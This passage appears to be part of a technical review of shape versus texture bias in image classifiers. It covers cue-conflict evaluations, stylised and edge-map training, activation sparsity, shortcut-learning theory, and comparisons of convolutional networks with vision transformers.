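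One test of convolution itself used a version of ResNet-50 that replaces every convolutional layer with local attention. A convolutional filter has fixed weights, but the weights in an attention layer depend on the content of the image as well as on position. The attention network had a shape bias of 20.2%, against 23.2% for a matching ResNet-50. This rules out fixed filters as the main cause. It is weaker evidence about narrow receptive fields, because each attention layer also covered only a small window.

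Wider filters seem to increase shape bias. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced RepLKNet, a convolutional network with filters up to 31 cells wide, and found that it had a much higher shape bias than networks with small filters. The same design with ordinary 3×3 filters scored about the same as a standard ResNet. The paper attributes the difference to the effective receptive field, the part of a unit's receptive field that noticeably affects its value. But *CAM Back Again* (2024) compared RepLKNet with two other recent convolutional networks and found that ranking them by effective receptive field gave a different order than ranking them by shape bias, so other factors must also matter.

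### Shape that the output doesn't use

A network can detect shape without basing its answers on shape. Hermann and colleagues froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on the activity of one layer at a time to name either the shape or the texture of the cue-conflict pictures. Guessing would score 6.25%.

The classifier added to AlexNet's last convolutional layer named the shape correctly for 77.9% of the pictures and the texture for 65.6%. The one added just before ResNet-50's last pooling step got 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks contained far more information about shape than their own answers suggested. Shape accuracy fell across AlexNet's final layers and across ResNet-50's last pooling step, so much of that information was lost near the output. The added classifiers may have used local contours rather than the whole outline,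 so these percentages don't measure global shape.

Changing which responses a trained network passes on can bring some of this information back. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, kept only the strongest responses of each filter and set the rest to zero. With the top 10% or 20% of responses, AlexNet and VGG-16 matched or beat the most shape-biased vision transformers in the comparison, without any change to their weights. They also synthesised textures from VGG-16's responses, as Gatys and colleagues had done, and found that leaving out the strongest responses removed most of the recognisable structure. Weak responses, spread over the whole picture, seem to carry most of the texture.

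Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, widened the spacing between the cells compared in each pooling step. They kept the convolutional filters frozen and retrained only the final classifier. Accuracy improved on sketches, illustrations and other collections in which shape matters most. They call texture bias inherent to convolution, but their result suggests that filters trained on photographs already respond to a good deal of useful shape information, and that later steps determine how much of it reaches the output.

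### When two cues predict the label equally well

Most photographs of elephants show both an elephant's shape and the texture of its skin. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which cue a network picks up in that situation, using synthetic images in which they controlled exactly how well each cue predicted the label. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The shapes were up to 128 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, at random positions and angles, and the networks saw every image uncropped.

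The researchers first measured how well a linear classifier could read colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two of these cues each predicted the label perfectly. The networks learned colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, the same order as before training. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the cue that was learned less well became harder to read than it had been with random weights, although it predicted the label just as well as the other cue.

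This is close to the opposite of texture bias, and both networks are convolutional. The test measured what the layers contained, not which cue the networks followed when cues conflicted, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolution always favours texture.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that a network can prefer an easy cue to a more reliable one. The inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros, and the network had no convolutions. Half of each list carried an easy cue, which a weighted sum could detect, and the other half carried a harder cue, which required comparing values with each other. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90% of the time.

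In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how often a cue indicates the right label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). Linear models showed almost no undue preference for the more available cue. Adding one layer of units that set negative values to zero, as most convolutional networks do, created such a preference, and it grew with depth. In images, size made a cue more available. When ResNet-18 learned from pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, it preferred the larger object even when the smaller one was more predictive.

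They also proved a version of this for a simplified, very wide network with one such layer. Let *a* be a cue's strength in the input, and let *μ* be how far the cue separates the two classes, so that a larger *μ* means a more predictive cue. The network depends more on cue 1 than on cue 2 when

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂

In the researchers' model, a cue that is right 90% of the time has *μ* = 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has *μ* = 0.84. The less reliable cue is therefore preferred once it is about 1.5 times as strong (1.28 / 0.84), whereas in a linear network the strengths make no difference. The proof relies on several approximations and predicts only the direction of the preference, but it agrees with the experiments.

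Applied to ImageNet, this suggests that networks may prefer texture because it covers more of the image than a contour does and because random crops often remove the outline but leave some of the surface. This explanation combines data and architecture. On this account, the photographs and crops make texture the more available cue, and a nonlinear network, convolutional or not, relies on it more than its predictivity justifies.

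### Is convolution the cause?

In *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Kayyam argues that texture bias is "fundamentally rooted in architectural inductive biases rather than data or optimization ...". He reasons that the narrow receptive fields of convolutional networks favour local detail over long-range structure, and that pooling discards the exact positions that define global shape.

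His experiment used images of 28 by 28 pixels showing either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at random sizes and positions. In the 5,000 training images, shape and texture always agreed, so a network could learn the task from either one. He trained four kinds of network, ten copies of each, without altering the images:

- a convolutional network
- a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer
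- a vision transformer
- a sparse convolutional network, which limits how many units respond, much like the networks of Li and colleagues

All four networks were nearly perfect on new images in which shape and texture agreed. When he swapped the textures, the networks mostly classified by texture, and their accuracy on shape fell sharply. They also did better on images with only texture than on images with only shape. The sparse network relied less on texture than the others, but this advantage disappeared when he repeated the test with textured images of handwritten digits and clothing.

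The multilayer perceptron is the main problem for Kayyam's explanation. It has no sliding filters, narrow receptive fields or pooling, and he notes that in such a network, reliance on texture "must emerge from data alone". Yet it also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so those parts can't be necessary for a texture preference.

The images probably made texture the easier cue. A circle ten pixels across differs from a ten-pixel square by only about 21 pixels, all at the corners, whereas stripes and dots differ throughout the interior. In the texture-only test, the pattern filled the whole image, which gave the networks more texture than they had seen in training. Kayyam acknowledges that it is hard to remove shape and leave texture intact. Hermann and Lampinen used larger shapes with fine textures, and their convolutional networks learned shape better than texture. Which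 cue a network prefers therefore depends on the images, even when both cues predict the label equally well.

Kayyam could reply that all four networks share something architectural, such as several layers of nonlinear units, and the results of Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues would support him. But that explanation would apply to deep networks in general, not specifically to convolutional ones. It would also weaken his case for his proposed remedies, such as networks that encode how parts fit together or send signals backwards between layers, because those networks are nonlinear too.

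He is more convincing when he separates two questions that are often confused, whether a network is inherently biased and which cue is more informative in natural photographs. Better training images can change a network's outputs without removing an underlying tendency. He argues that data-based fixes do this, and that the networks rely on texture again when the images change.

Lu and colleagues' results support him on stylised training but not on their own method. Besides cue-conflict pictures, they tested networks on scenes whose parts form a hidden shape, which a viewer can find only by relating distant parts of the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 8.7% of the time. One trained on stylised images reached only 14.3%, although such networks are among the most shape-biased on cue-conflict pictures. But a ResNet-50 with the same convolutions and pooling, trained on ImageNet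 photographs with the strongest developmental schedule, reached 36.2%. Changing only the training images had quadrupled the score, though the network still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes, so the architecture may also limit performance.

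## Can networks be trained to prefer shape, and does it help?

Networks can learn to prefer shape. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raises ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The benefit is harder to establish, because the network with 81% shape bias is much less accurate on ordinary photographs, and a version with improved accuracy on them has a shape bias of only 20%. Researchers have since raised shape bias in several other ways, and most of their comparisons suggest that it poorly predicts accuracy on corrupted or unfamiliar images.

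### Training on stylised photographs

To make Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The style-transfer method behind the cue-conflict pictures adjusts each image over many steps, which would have taken far too long for more than a million photographs, so they used a faster method called adaptive instance normalisation. One network turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps. The method then shifts and rescales each of the photograph's maps so that its average and spread, which describe how strongly a pattern appears across the picture, match those of the painting's map. Another network turns the result back into a picture. The peaks in each map stay in the same places, so a lemur keeps its outline while its fur turns into brushstrokes.

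Because the painting is chosen at random, its brushstrokes don't predict the class. A filter for lemur fur no longer lowers the loss, so the network has to use what remains, mostly contours.

The researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on the stylised pictures for 60 more passes. Its shape bias rose to 81%, and AlexNet and VGG-16 also moved towards shape. The training and test pictures came from different style-transfer methods, so the network can't have scored well just by learning the quirks of one method. But both methods give a photograph the texture of another image, so the cue-conflict pictures are much more like this network's training data than like that of a network trained only on photographs. *The Shape of Events* also raises this objection but mistakenly treats the two methods as one.

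### Accuracy, object detection and damaged images

Geirhos and colleagues compared the standard ResNet-50 with three others. One trained on stylised pictures alone, one on stylised and ordinary pictures together, and the last had the mixed training followed by 60 passes on ordinary ImageNet. They tested all four in three ways:

- top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs
- object detection, in which a larger system built on the network draws boxes around objects in a photograph (the score is a percentage, and a box has to overlap the true one by at least half)
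- ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression (the score is an error relative to AlexNet's, so 100 means as bad as AlexNet)

The shape biases in the table are from Gavrikov and Keuper's later measurements of the same four networks in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy | Object detection | Error on damaged images |
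|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 33 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 20 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The 2018 paper's title ends with "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", but these figures give that claim little support. The network in the second row, which had by far the highest shape bias, lost 16 points of accuracy, gained nothing in detection and did slightly worse on damaged images. The network in the last row beat the standard one on all three tests with about the same shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain in detection to shape because a bounding box follows an object's outline. If that were the reason, the network in the second row should have gained the most.

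The stylised pictures helped when the network also trained on ordinary ones. Longer training could explain some of the improvement, because the network in the last row had many more training passes than the standard one. A later control makes this less likely, since doubling the length of ordinary training left ResNet-50's accuracy at 76.4%.

The best evidence for the original claim comes from a separate set of tests in which Geirhos and colleagues distorted photographs by adding noise, reducing contrast, removing coarse or fine detail, and scrambling contours. The network trained only on stylised pictures beat the standard one on almost all of these tests and came close to human accuracy, although it had never trained on any of the distortions. It did worse only on blurred images, and the researchers suggested this was because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come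 to depend on sharp edges.

The results on ImageNet-C were less favourable. The same network had a lower error than the standard one on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage, including all three kinds of noise. But its error was higher on out-of-focus images (88.8 against 74.7), brightened images (79.0 against 56.6) and compressed images (89.3 against 76.8). The two networks had nearly equal average errors, but this one started 16 points behind on undamaged photographs, so damage raised its error by less.

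### Edge maps and random styles

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, removed texture completely by turning each photograph into a line drawing. They traced the contours with an edge-detection network, then set every pixel to black or white. To limit the computation, they used ResNet-18 and 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with about 25,800 training photographs.

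The network first trained on the drawings alone for 75 passes, then on drawings and photographs together for another 75. In the second stage, the researchers weighted errors on drawings only a hundredth as heavily as errors on photographs, because a larger weight lowered accuracy on photographs. They also froze the first convolutional layer, which preserved more of the preference for shape.

The network still picked up texture once photographs entered its training. To counter this, Mummadi and colleagues added a step they call style randomization, which changes the feature maps inside the network while it trains on photographs:

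*X̂*ᵢ = *σ̂*ᵢ · (*X*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ + *μ̂*ᵢ

Here *X*ᵢ is a feature map, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are its mean and standard deviation. The program draws a new standard deviation *σ̂*ᵢ at random between 0.1 and 1, and a new mean *μ̂*ᵢ between −1 and 1. Suppose a map has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A cell with the value 7 is then two standard deviations above the mean. If the new standard deviation is 0.4 and the new mean is −0.5, the cell's value becomes 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.3. It is still two standard deviations above the mean, so the pattern stays in the same place, but its overall strength is random. Stylized-ImageNet was made with the same operation, using a painting's statistics instead of random numbers.

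The researchers tested the networks on the 400 cue-conflict pictures whose shape belonged to one of the 20 classes. The ordinary network named the shape in 63 of them, and style randomization raised this to 86. Networks trained on edge maps named the shape in 155 pictures without style randomization and 193 with it. Networks trained on stylised photographs did so in 144 without it and 156 with it.

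### Labels for both cues

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, tried to make networks learn both cues rather than suppress texture. They first trained one network to classify conflict pictures by shape and another to classify them by texture, and found that the two made different mistakes. The shape network did well on obelisks and badly on fur coats, while the texture network did well on brain coral and badly on trolleybuses, whose sides carry changing advertisements. The shape network classified a photograph of a fur coat as "poncho", and the texture network classified it as "Egyptian cat".

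Their method combines pairs of training photographs by style transfer, for example a chimpanzee's shape with a lemon's texture, and gives each picture a label that is split between the two classes:

*ỹ* = *γ* · *y*ₛ + (1 − *γ*) · *y*ₜ

For a picture with a chimpanzee's shape and a lemon's texture, the training target is *γy*ₛ + (1 − *γ*)*y*ₜ, where *y*ₛ is the shape class and *y*ₜ is the texture class. With the paper's value of *γ* = 0.8, the target is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network trains on these conflict pictures and on ordinary photographs, and normalises the two kinds separately so that the statistics of the conflict pictures don't distort its handling of photographs.

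Training on pictures labelled for both shape and texture raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9%, and that of the deeper ResNet-152 from 78.6% to 79.8%. Doubling the length of ordinary training raised ResNet-152 only to 79.1%. For ResNet-50, relative error on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C fell from 75.0 to 67.5, and accuracy on sketches rose from 23.8% to 28.4%. Training on the same pictures with shape labels alone gave 27.9% on sketches but no gain on ordinary photographs. The shape-only network was also slightly worse than the standard one at recognising materials such as fabric and stone (73.3% against 74.6%), while the network trained with both labels scored 75.8%.

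Gavrikov and Keuper measured a shape bias of 26% for the ResNet-50 trained with both labels. By that score it is still strongly texture-biased, though it improved on nearly every test that Li, Yu and colleagues ran.

### Keeping the strongest responses

Shape bias can also rise without any stylised pictures, as it did when Li, Li and colleagues kept only the strongest responses of trained networks. For cell (*j*, *k*) of map *i* the rule is

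*X*′ᵢⱼₖ = *X*ᵢⱼₖ if |*X*ᵢⱼₖ| is among the *K* largest values in map *i*, and 0 otherwise

In a map of 14 by 14 cells, keeping the top 10% leaves about 20 of the 196 values.

The researchers also built the rule into training by adding a layer to a ResNet-18 that kept only the strongest 20% of values in each map. They trained the network on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, chosen for their distinctive shapes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly, from 87.8% to 89.4% on one set and from 81.3% to 83.4% on the other. Accuracy on stylised versions rose more, from 49.3% to 55.4% and from 52.4% to 59.7%. When they replaced all the surviving values in a map with their average, accuracy on stylised pictures stayed at or above the level of the ordinary network. Much of the useful information therefore seems to lie in where the strong responses are.

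The paper describes this as greater robustness, but it tested only robustness to misleading textures, not to noise or blur. The ten classes also have distinctive shapes, which makes them an easy case for a network that uses shape.

### Learning from an event camera

*The Shape of Events*, from September 2026, takes its training signal from event cameras, whose pixels record only changes in brightness. A plain, still surface produces no signal and a moving contour produces a strong one, so the recordings contain edges more reliably than texture.

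The researchers trained a teacher network on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. They then trained an ordinary ResNet-34, the student, on the photographs themselves, using both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities for the matching recording. The loss is

*L* = (1 − *α*) · *L*(labels) + *α* · *T*² · *L*(teacher)

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, after a temperature of *T* = 3 evens out both sets so that the teacher's less likely answers also count. The main experiment used *α* = 0.2.

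The student's shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Part of the loss probably comes from the teacher, which classified only 48.4% of its own recordings correctly. The student gained 4.4 points on sketches and was less sensitive to hue changes and fine-grained noise. It also scored 1.6 points higher on average across 19 other image tasks when the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on top.

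A second student, whose teacher had trained on line drawings of ImageNet, gained almost as much on sketches (4.2 points), with a shape bias of only 27.0%. A ResNet-34 trained on stylised and ordinary photographs gained 7.1 points on sketches but fell below the baseline on 12 of the 19 other tasks. The event-camera student was the only one of six alternatives to improve results on sketches, hue changes, fine-grained noise and the other tasks together. Its advantage shrank in larger networks and depended on the type of damage. It was more robust than the baseline to JPEG compression but lost more under heavy pixelation, which breaks up edges.

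### Does the shape bias cause the robustness?

Every method so far changes the training signal or the network's computation along with the shape bias, so a gain in robustness could come from the shape bias or from the other change. Training on stylised pictures, for example, is also a form of data augmentation. Each painting changes a photograph's colours, contrast and fine detail in a new way, and a network trained on this variation may cope better with noise or fog regardless of how it weighs shape.

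Mummadi and colleagues tested this by varying the components of the training pictures separately. All of their networks correctly classified about 87% of undamaged photographs, so their scores on damaged ones are comparable. Every network except the first also trained on ordinary photographs in its second stage. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers to 100 cue-conflict pictures, the resulting shape bias, and average accuracy on 15 kinds of damage.

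| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

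Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on damaged images by almost three points. The blended pictures gave the best accuracy on damaged images, with far fewer shape answers than the other altered pictures. Every network trained with stylised pictures did much better than those trained without them. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variation in style produces the robustness and that the shape bias is "only a byproduct".

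The edge-map study measured shape bias by the number of shape answers. By the standard ratio, the edge-map network is less shape-biased than the stylised one (75% against 94%), so comparing those two networks alone gives no evidence against the view that shape bias improves robustness. The stronger evidence is that edge-map training more than tripled the ratio compared with ordinary training but did not improve robustness. The test used only 100 pictures, but larger tests gave similar results. In ResNet-50, edge maps lowered accuracy on damaged images from 58.0% to 52.2%. With 200 classes, adding edge maps to stylised training raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 and lowered accuracy on damaged images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

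An experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks already have much of what they need to handle damaged images and classify by shape. They froze all the filters of the network trained on photographs and adapted only its normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each feature map. Adapting these layers to blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adapting them to stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. This isn't a practical remedy, since the network trained on the damage it would face, but it fits the earlier evidence that networks detect more shape than they use in their answers.

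The labels matter as well as the variety of the pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper tested ResNet-50s trained on the conflict pictures of Li, Yu and colleagues under different labels. On images with artificial damage, the network trained on shape labels was right 47.6% of the time and the one trained on both shape and texture labels 48.3%. The one trained on texture labels was right 41.8% of the time, barely more than the 41.1% from ordinary training. Altered surfaces therefore helped only when most of the label still followed the object's shape. This fits the augmentation account, in which a network learns to ignore whatever varies while the label stays fixed, but it makes that account harder to distinguish from learning about shape.

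### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether the shape-bias score predicts performance across many kinds of training. They compared 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without extra data, using a single architecture because networks with different architectures differ in much besides their biases. Fifteen were adversarially trained. The rest included networks trained with various image distortions, without labels, on stylised images or with recent recipes for high accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper ranked the networks by shape bias and by accuracy on several groups of tests, and checked how well the rankings agreed.

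The clearest pattern was that networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Shape bias did not reliably predict accuracy on damaged photographs, as these six networks show. The figures are percentages, and the third column is accuracy on the damaged images, not the relative error used earlier.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Damaged photographs | Sketches |
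|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent recipe for high accuracy | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 28.4 |
| Standard | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 |
| PixMix, which blends in other images | 26 | 78.1 | 53.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, two kinds of distortion | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 |
| Adversarial training with large changes | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| Stylised pictures only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 |

The network that did best on damaged photographs had a shape bias near the middle of the scale, and the two with the highest shape bias did worse than the standard network. Among adversarially trained networks, both resistance to adversarial changes and performance on sketches, stylised images and similar material peaked at a shape bias of about 50%. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated with better results only on sketches and similar material, and only moderately. Those tests include stylised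 photographs, which resemble the images used to measure shape bias, so part of the correlation comes from that resemblance.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) suggests why adversarial training can raise the shape-bias score without general benefits. It found that these networks have smooth filters that block pixel-level noise, and that their individual units respond to simple features, with no strong bias towards either shape or texture. Smoother filters make fine texture harder to use, which is enough to shift answers towards shape.

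Gavrikov and Keuper's study is correlational, and they acknowledge that their adversarially trained networks all used nearly identical training recipes. Their result for ordinary accuracy also depends on using the cue-conflict score to measure shape preference. Kim and colleagues used separate shape and texture pictures and found the opposite, that networks with a stronger preference for shape were more accurate.

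### Which kinds of damage favour shape

An average over 15 kinds of image damage can hide cases where texture is the more reliable cue. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using a subset of ImageNet with 64 classes of animals and 64 classes of man-made objects, and about 1,300 pictures per class.

The researchers first trained ResNet-50s on pictures that kept mainly one cue. For shape, they used edge drawings or maps that highlight the less repetitive parts of a picture. For texture, they cut photographs into squares and shuffled them. Which cue worked better depended on the objects. The texture network scored higher on animals (75% against 68%), and the shape network scored higher on man-made objects (72% against 64%). On damaged test pictures, the two networks were almost even on animals (26%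 for texture, 24% for shape), but the shape network was well ahead on man-made objects (33% against 20%).

They then trained two networks on all 128 classes, replacing half of the photographs with shape pictures for one network and with shuffled pictures for the other. They repeated the comparison with AugMix, which applies random chains of simple edits to training images. One version used only edits that change colours but not shapes, another only edits that move or tilt the image, and a third used both. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over each group of damage types.

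| Training | All 15 kinds | Noise | Blur | Elastic warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half shape pictures | 45.6 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 56.6 |
| Half shuffled pictures | 41.3 | 20.1 | 44.9 | 60.5 |
| AugMix, colour edits | 58.1 | 52.0 | 48.7 | 64.4 |
| AugMix, spatial edits | 55.4 | 40.4 | 59.2 | 69.6 |
| AugMix, all edits | 61.5 | 55.8 | 58.0 | 68.4 |

The networks pushed towards shape did better on average and much better on noise. Those pushed towards texture did better on every kind of blur in the first comparison, and on blur and elastic warping overall in both. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to blur and warping disturbing contours more than texture. That is plausible for warping, but blur also wipes out fine texture, so a simpler reading is that a network trained on crisp line drawings needs crisp lines. This reading also matches the 2018 result, where stylised training helped with noise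 and hurt with blur.

This design doesn't separate shape bias from augmentation any better than the earlier ones, because the networks trained on different images. For instance, spatial edits resemble elastic warping, so training on one probably helps with the other. Still, the results are enough to reject the general rule that shape is the safer cue. Qiu and colleagues responded with a method that weights shape and texture separately for each image, and they report better robustness than with popular augmentations.

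*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found a different trade-off. Among networks trained with different augmentations, those with a higher shape bias were usually more accurate on images in unfamiliar styles but less accurate on a group of tests labelled "noise". The noise result conflicts with the gains in the 2018 paper and in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the kinds of noise differ. The paper advises against trying to improve robustness by raising shape bias.

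By contrast, *Shift from Texture-Bias to Shape-Bias* blames texture bias for part of networks' weakness to noise, and proposes adding deformed object shapes to the training data. It argues that earlier methods failed to produce truly shape-biased networks because they varied the texture of the training images but not the shapes. If so, the stylised and edge-trained networks were a weak test of whether shape bias helps. But adding deformed shapes is also a form of augmentation, so better results from this method would not show whether shape bias or augmentation caused the improvement.

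Later work has mostly strengthened the conclusion of Mummadi and colleagues that a higher shape-bias score is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. The 2026 event-camera results also fit this conclusion, with gains on some kinds of damage and losses on others. But these studies mainly test the cue-conflict score, which can rise when a network merely gets worse at recognising texture. They do not show whether a network that recognised global shape as well as people do would be more robust, because none of the networks tested comes close enough to that ability.

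## Are vision transformers less texture-biased?

Vision transformers usually name the shape in cue-conflict images more often than convolutional networks do. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* reports a shape bias of 21% for ResNet-50, 42% for a large transformer trained on 14 million images, 87% for a much larger one trained on four billion, and 96% for people. But these networks differ in size and training data as well as design, and a high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network recognises whole objects.

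### Patches and attention

A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of squares called patches. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and passes the lists through a series of attention layers. In each layer, the new description of patch *i* includes a weighted average over all the patches:

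*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is a list of numbers computed from patch *j*, and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to one. The network computes the weights from the patches' contents, so they vary between images, whereas a convolutional filter uses the same weights for every image. In many designs, an extra list called the class token collects information from all the patches in the same way, and the network uses that list to classify the image.

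A unit in VGG-19's first layer covers only 3 pixels across, but a transformer's first layer can relate a cat's ear to its tail. That might make global shape easier to learn, but the network doesn't have to use it. A 16-pixel patch can show fur, and a transformer can add up evidence from separate patches much as a BagNet does. Without the position codes, the class token would be the same however the patches were arranged. Attention over small windows doesn't seem to help either, since the attention version of ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues tested was about as texture-biased as the original.

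### The first comparisons

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) found that four vision transformers had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50. All five models had trained on the full ImageNet collection and then on the 1,000-class version, so the choice of training images can't explain the difference.

The researchers also tested whether the networks made the same mistakes as people. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same picture, corrected for chance. If two observers are each right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. By this measure, the transformers were closer to people than ResNet was.

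Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer was given, so mistaking a car for a truck counts the same as mistaking it for a dog. Tuli and colleagues therefore sorted the errors into 240 types, one for each way of confusing one of the 16 categories with another, and compared how people's and networks' errors were spread over these types. ResNet was closer to people on this measure. The researchers point out that the shape-bias score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, which make up most of the mistakes. The paper's abstract says only that the transformers' errors are more consistent with people's, although the results were mixed.

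They then trained the smallest transformer and the ResNet further on rotated, blurred, noisy and otherwise altered photographs. Both became more shape-biased, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's, and the similarity between the transformer's errors and people's didn't change significantly. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's mistakes more human-like.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, which has 23 million. When they trained DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet alone, its shape bias reached 93%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 52.5%. To combine shape bias with accuracy, they added a second, shape token that learned from a shape-biased ResNet-50. The class token then had a shape bias of 39%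 and an accuracy of 75.3%, and the shape token had 47% and 67.7%. The difference between the tokens is modest for a method meant to give each its own cue.

Some of their other results make it less likely that these transformers depend on the whole object. With half of the patches blacked out at random, DeiT-S still classified 70% of photographs correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly. The transformers also coped better when the researchers shuffled the patches, which should hurt a network that depends on an object's overall form. The suppression tests by Burgert and colleagues support this, since their ViT lost little accuracy without global shape, about as little as a ResNet-50 with modern training.

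### Architecture or training?

One weakness of the comparison of DeiT-S with ResNet-50 is that transformers usually train on heavily altered photographs, which also raise the shape bias of convolutional networks. Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021) removed most of this difference in *How to augment your ViTs?*. They trained ResNet-50s and small vision transformers from scratch on the same 1,000-class ImageNet, for 100 epochs each, and tried the same set of image alterations on both. The ResNet-50s had a much lower shape bias than the transformers. Some training settings still differed, but this is probably the best evidence that the architecture itself matters.

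Training also affected shape bias. Adding a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different answers to a photograph and two altered copies of it, greatly raised the transformer's shape bias. Of the alterations tested, StyleAug gave both architectures their highest shape bias. It blends each photograph about half and half with a copy in the style of another photograph. Combined with the consistency loss, it also gave the transformer its best accuracy on ordinary and damaged photographs.

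Patch size also affects shape bias. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that transformers with 32-pixel patches named the shape more often than those with 16-pixel patches, although they did worse on ordinary photographs. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) found the same with DeiT, and that larger transformers had a higher shape bias. The first paper suggests that larger patches preserve more of an object's shape. They may also lose more texture, because the network represents four times as many pixels in each patch with the same number of values.

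The best early evidence on the effect of the amount of training data concerns robustness. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of unfamiliar pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Transformers trained on one million photographs were more accurate on these sets than standard convolutional networks, and training on 14 million improved them again. The largest gains came from data, and convolutional networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures beat a transformer trained on one million. More data improved accuracy, but this doesn't show that it reduced texture bias. The paper reports only that the transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks.

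Architecture also had little effect on which sketches the networks got wrong. Most networks, including transformers, got the same sketches wrong, and these differed from the ones people got wrong. The main exceptions were some networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data may learn the same shortcuts whatever their architecture.

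*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. When trained on ordinary labels, the transformers were more shape-biased. CLIP instead learns to match pictures with their captions, and it classifies a new picture by finding the class name that fits best. CLIP training raised the shape bias of both designs and made the gap between them marginal. Older convolutional networks may benefit less, since a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did very badly on the 17 sets of unfamiliar pictures.

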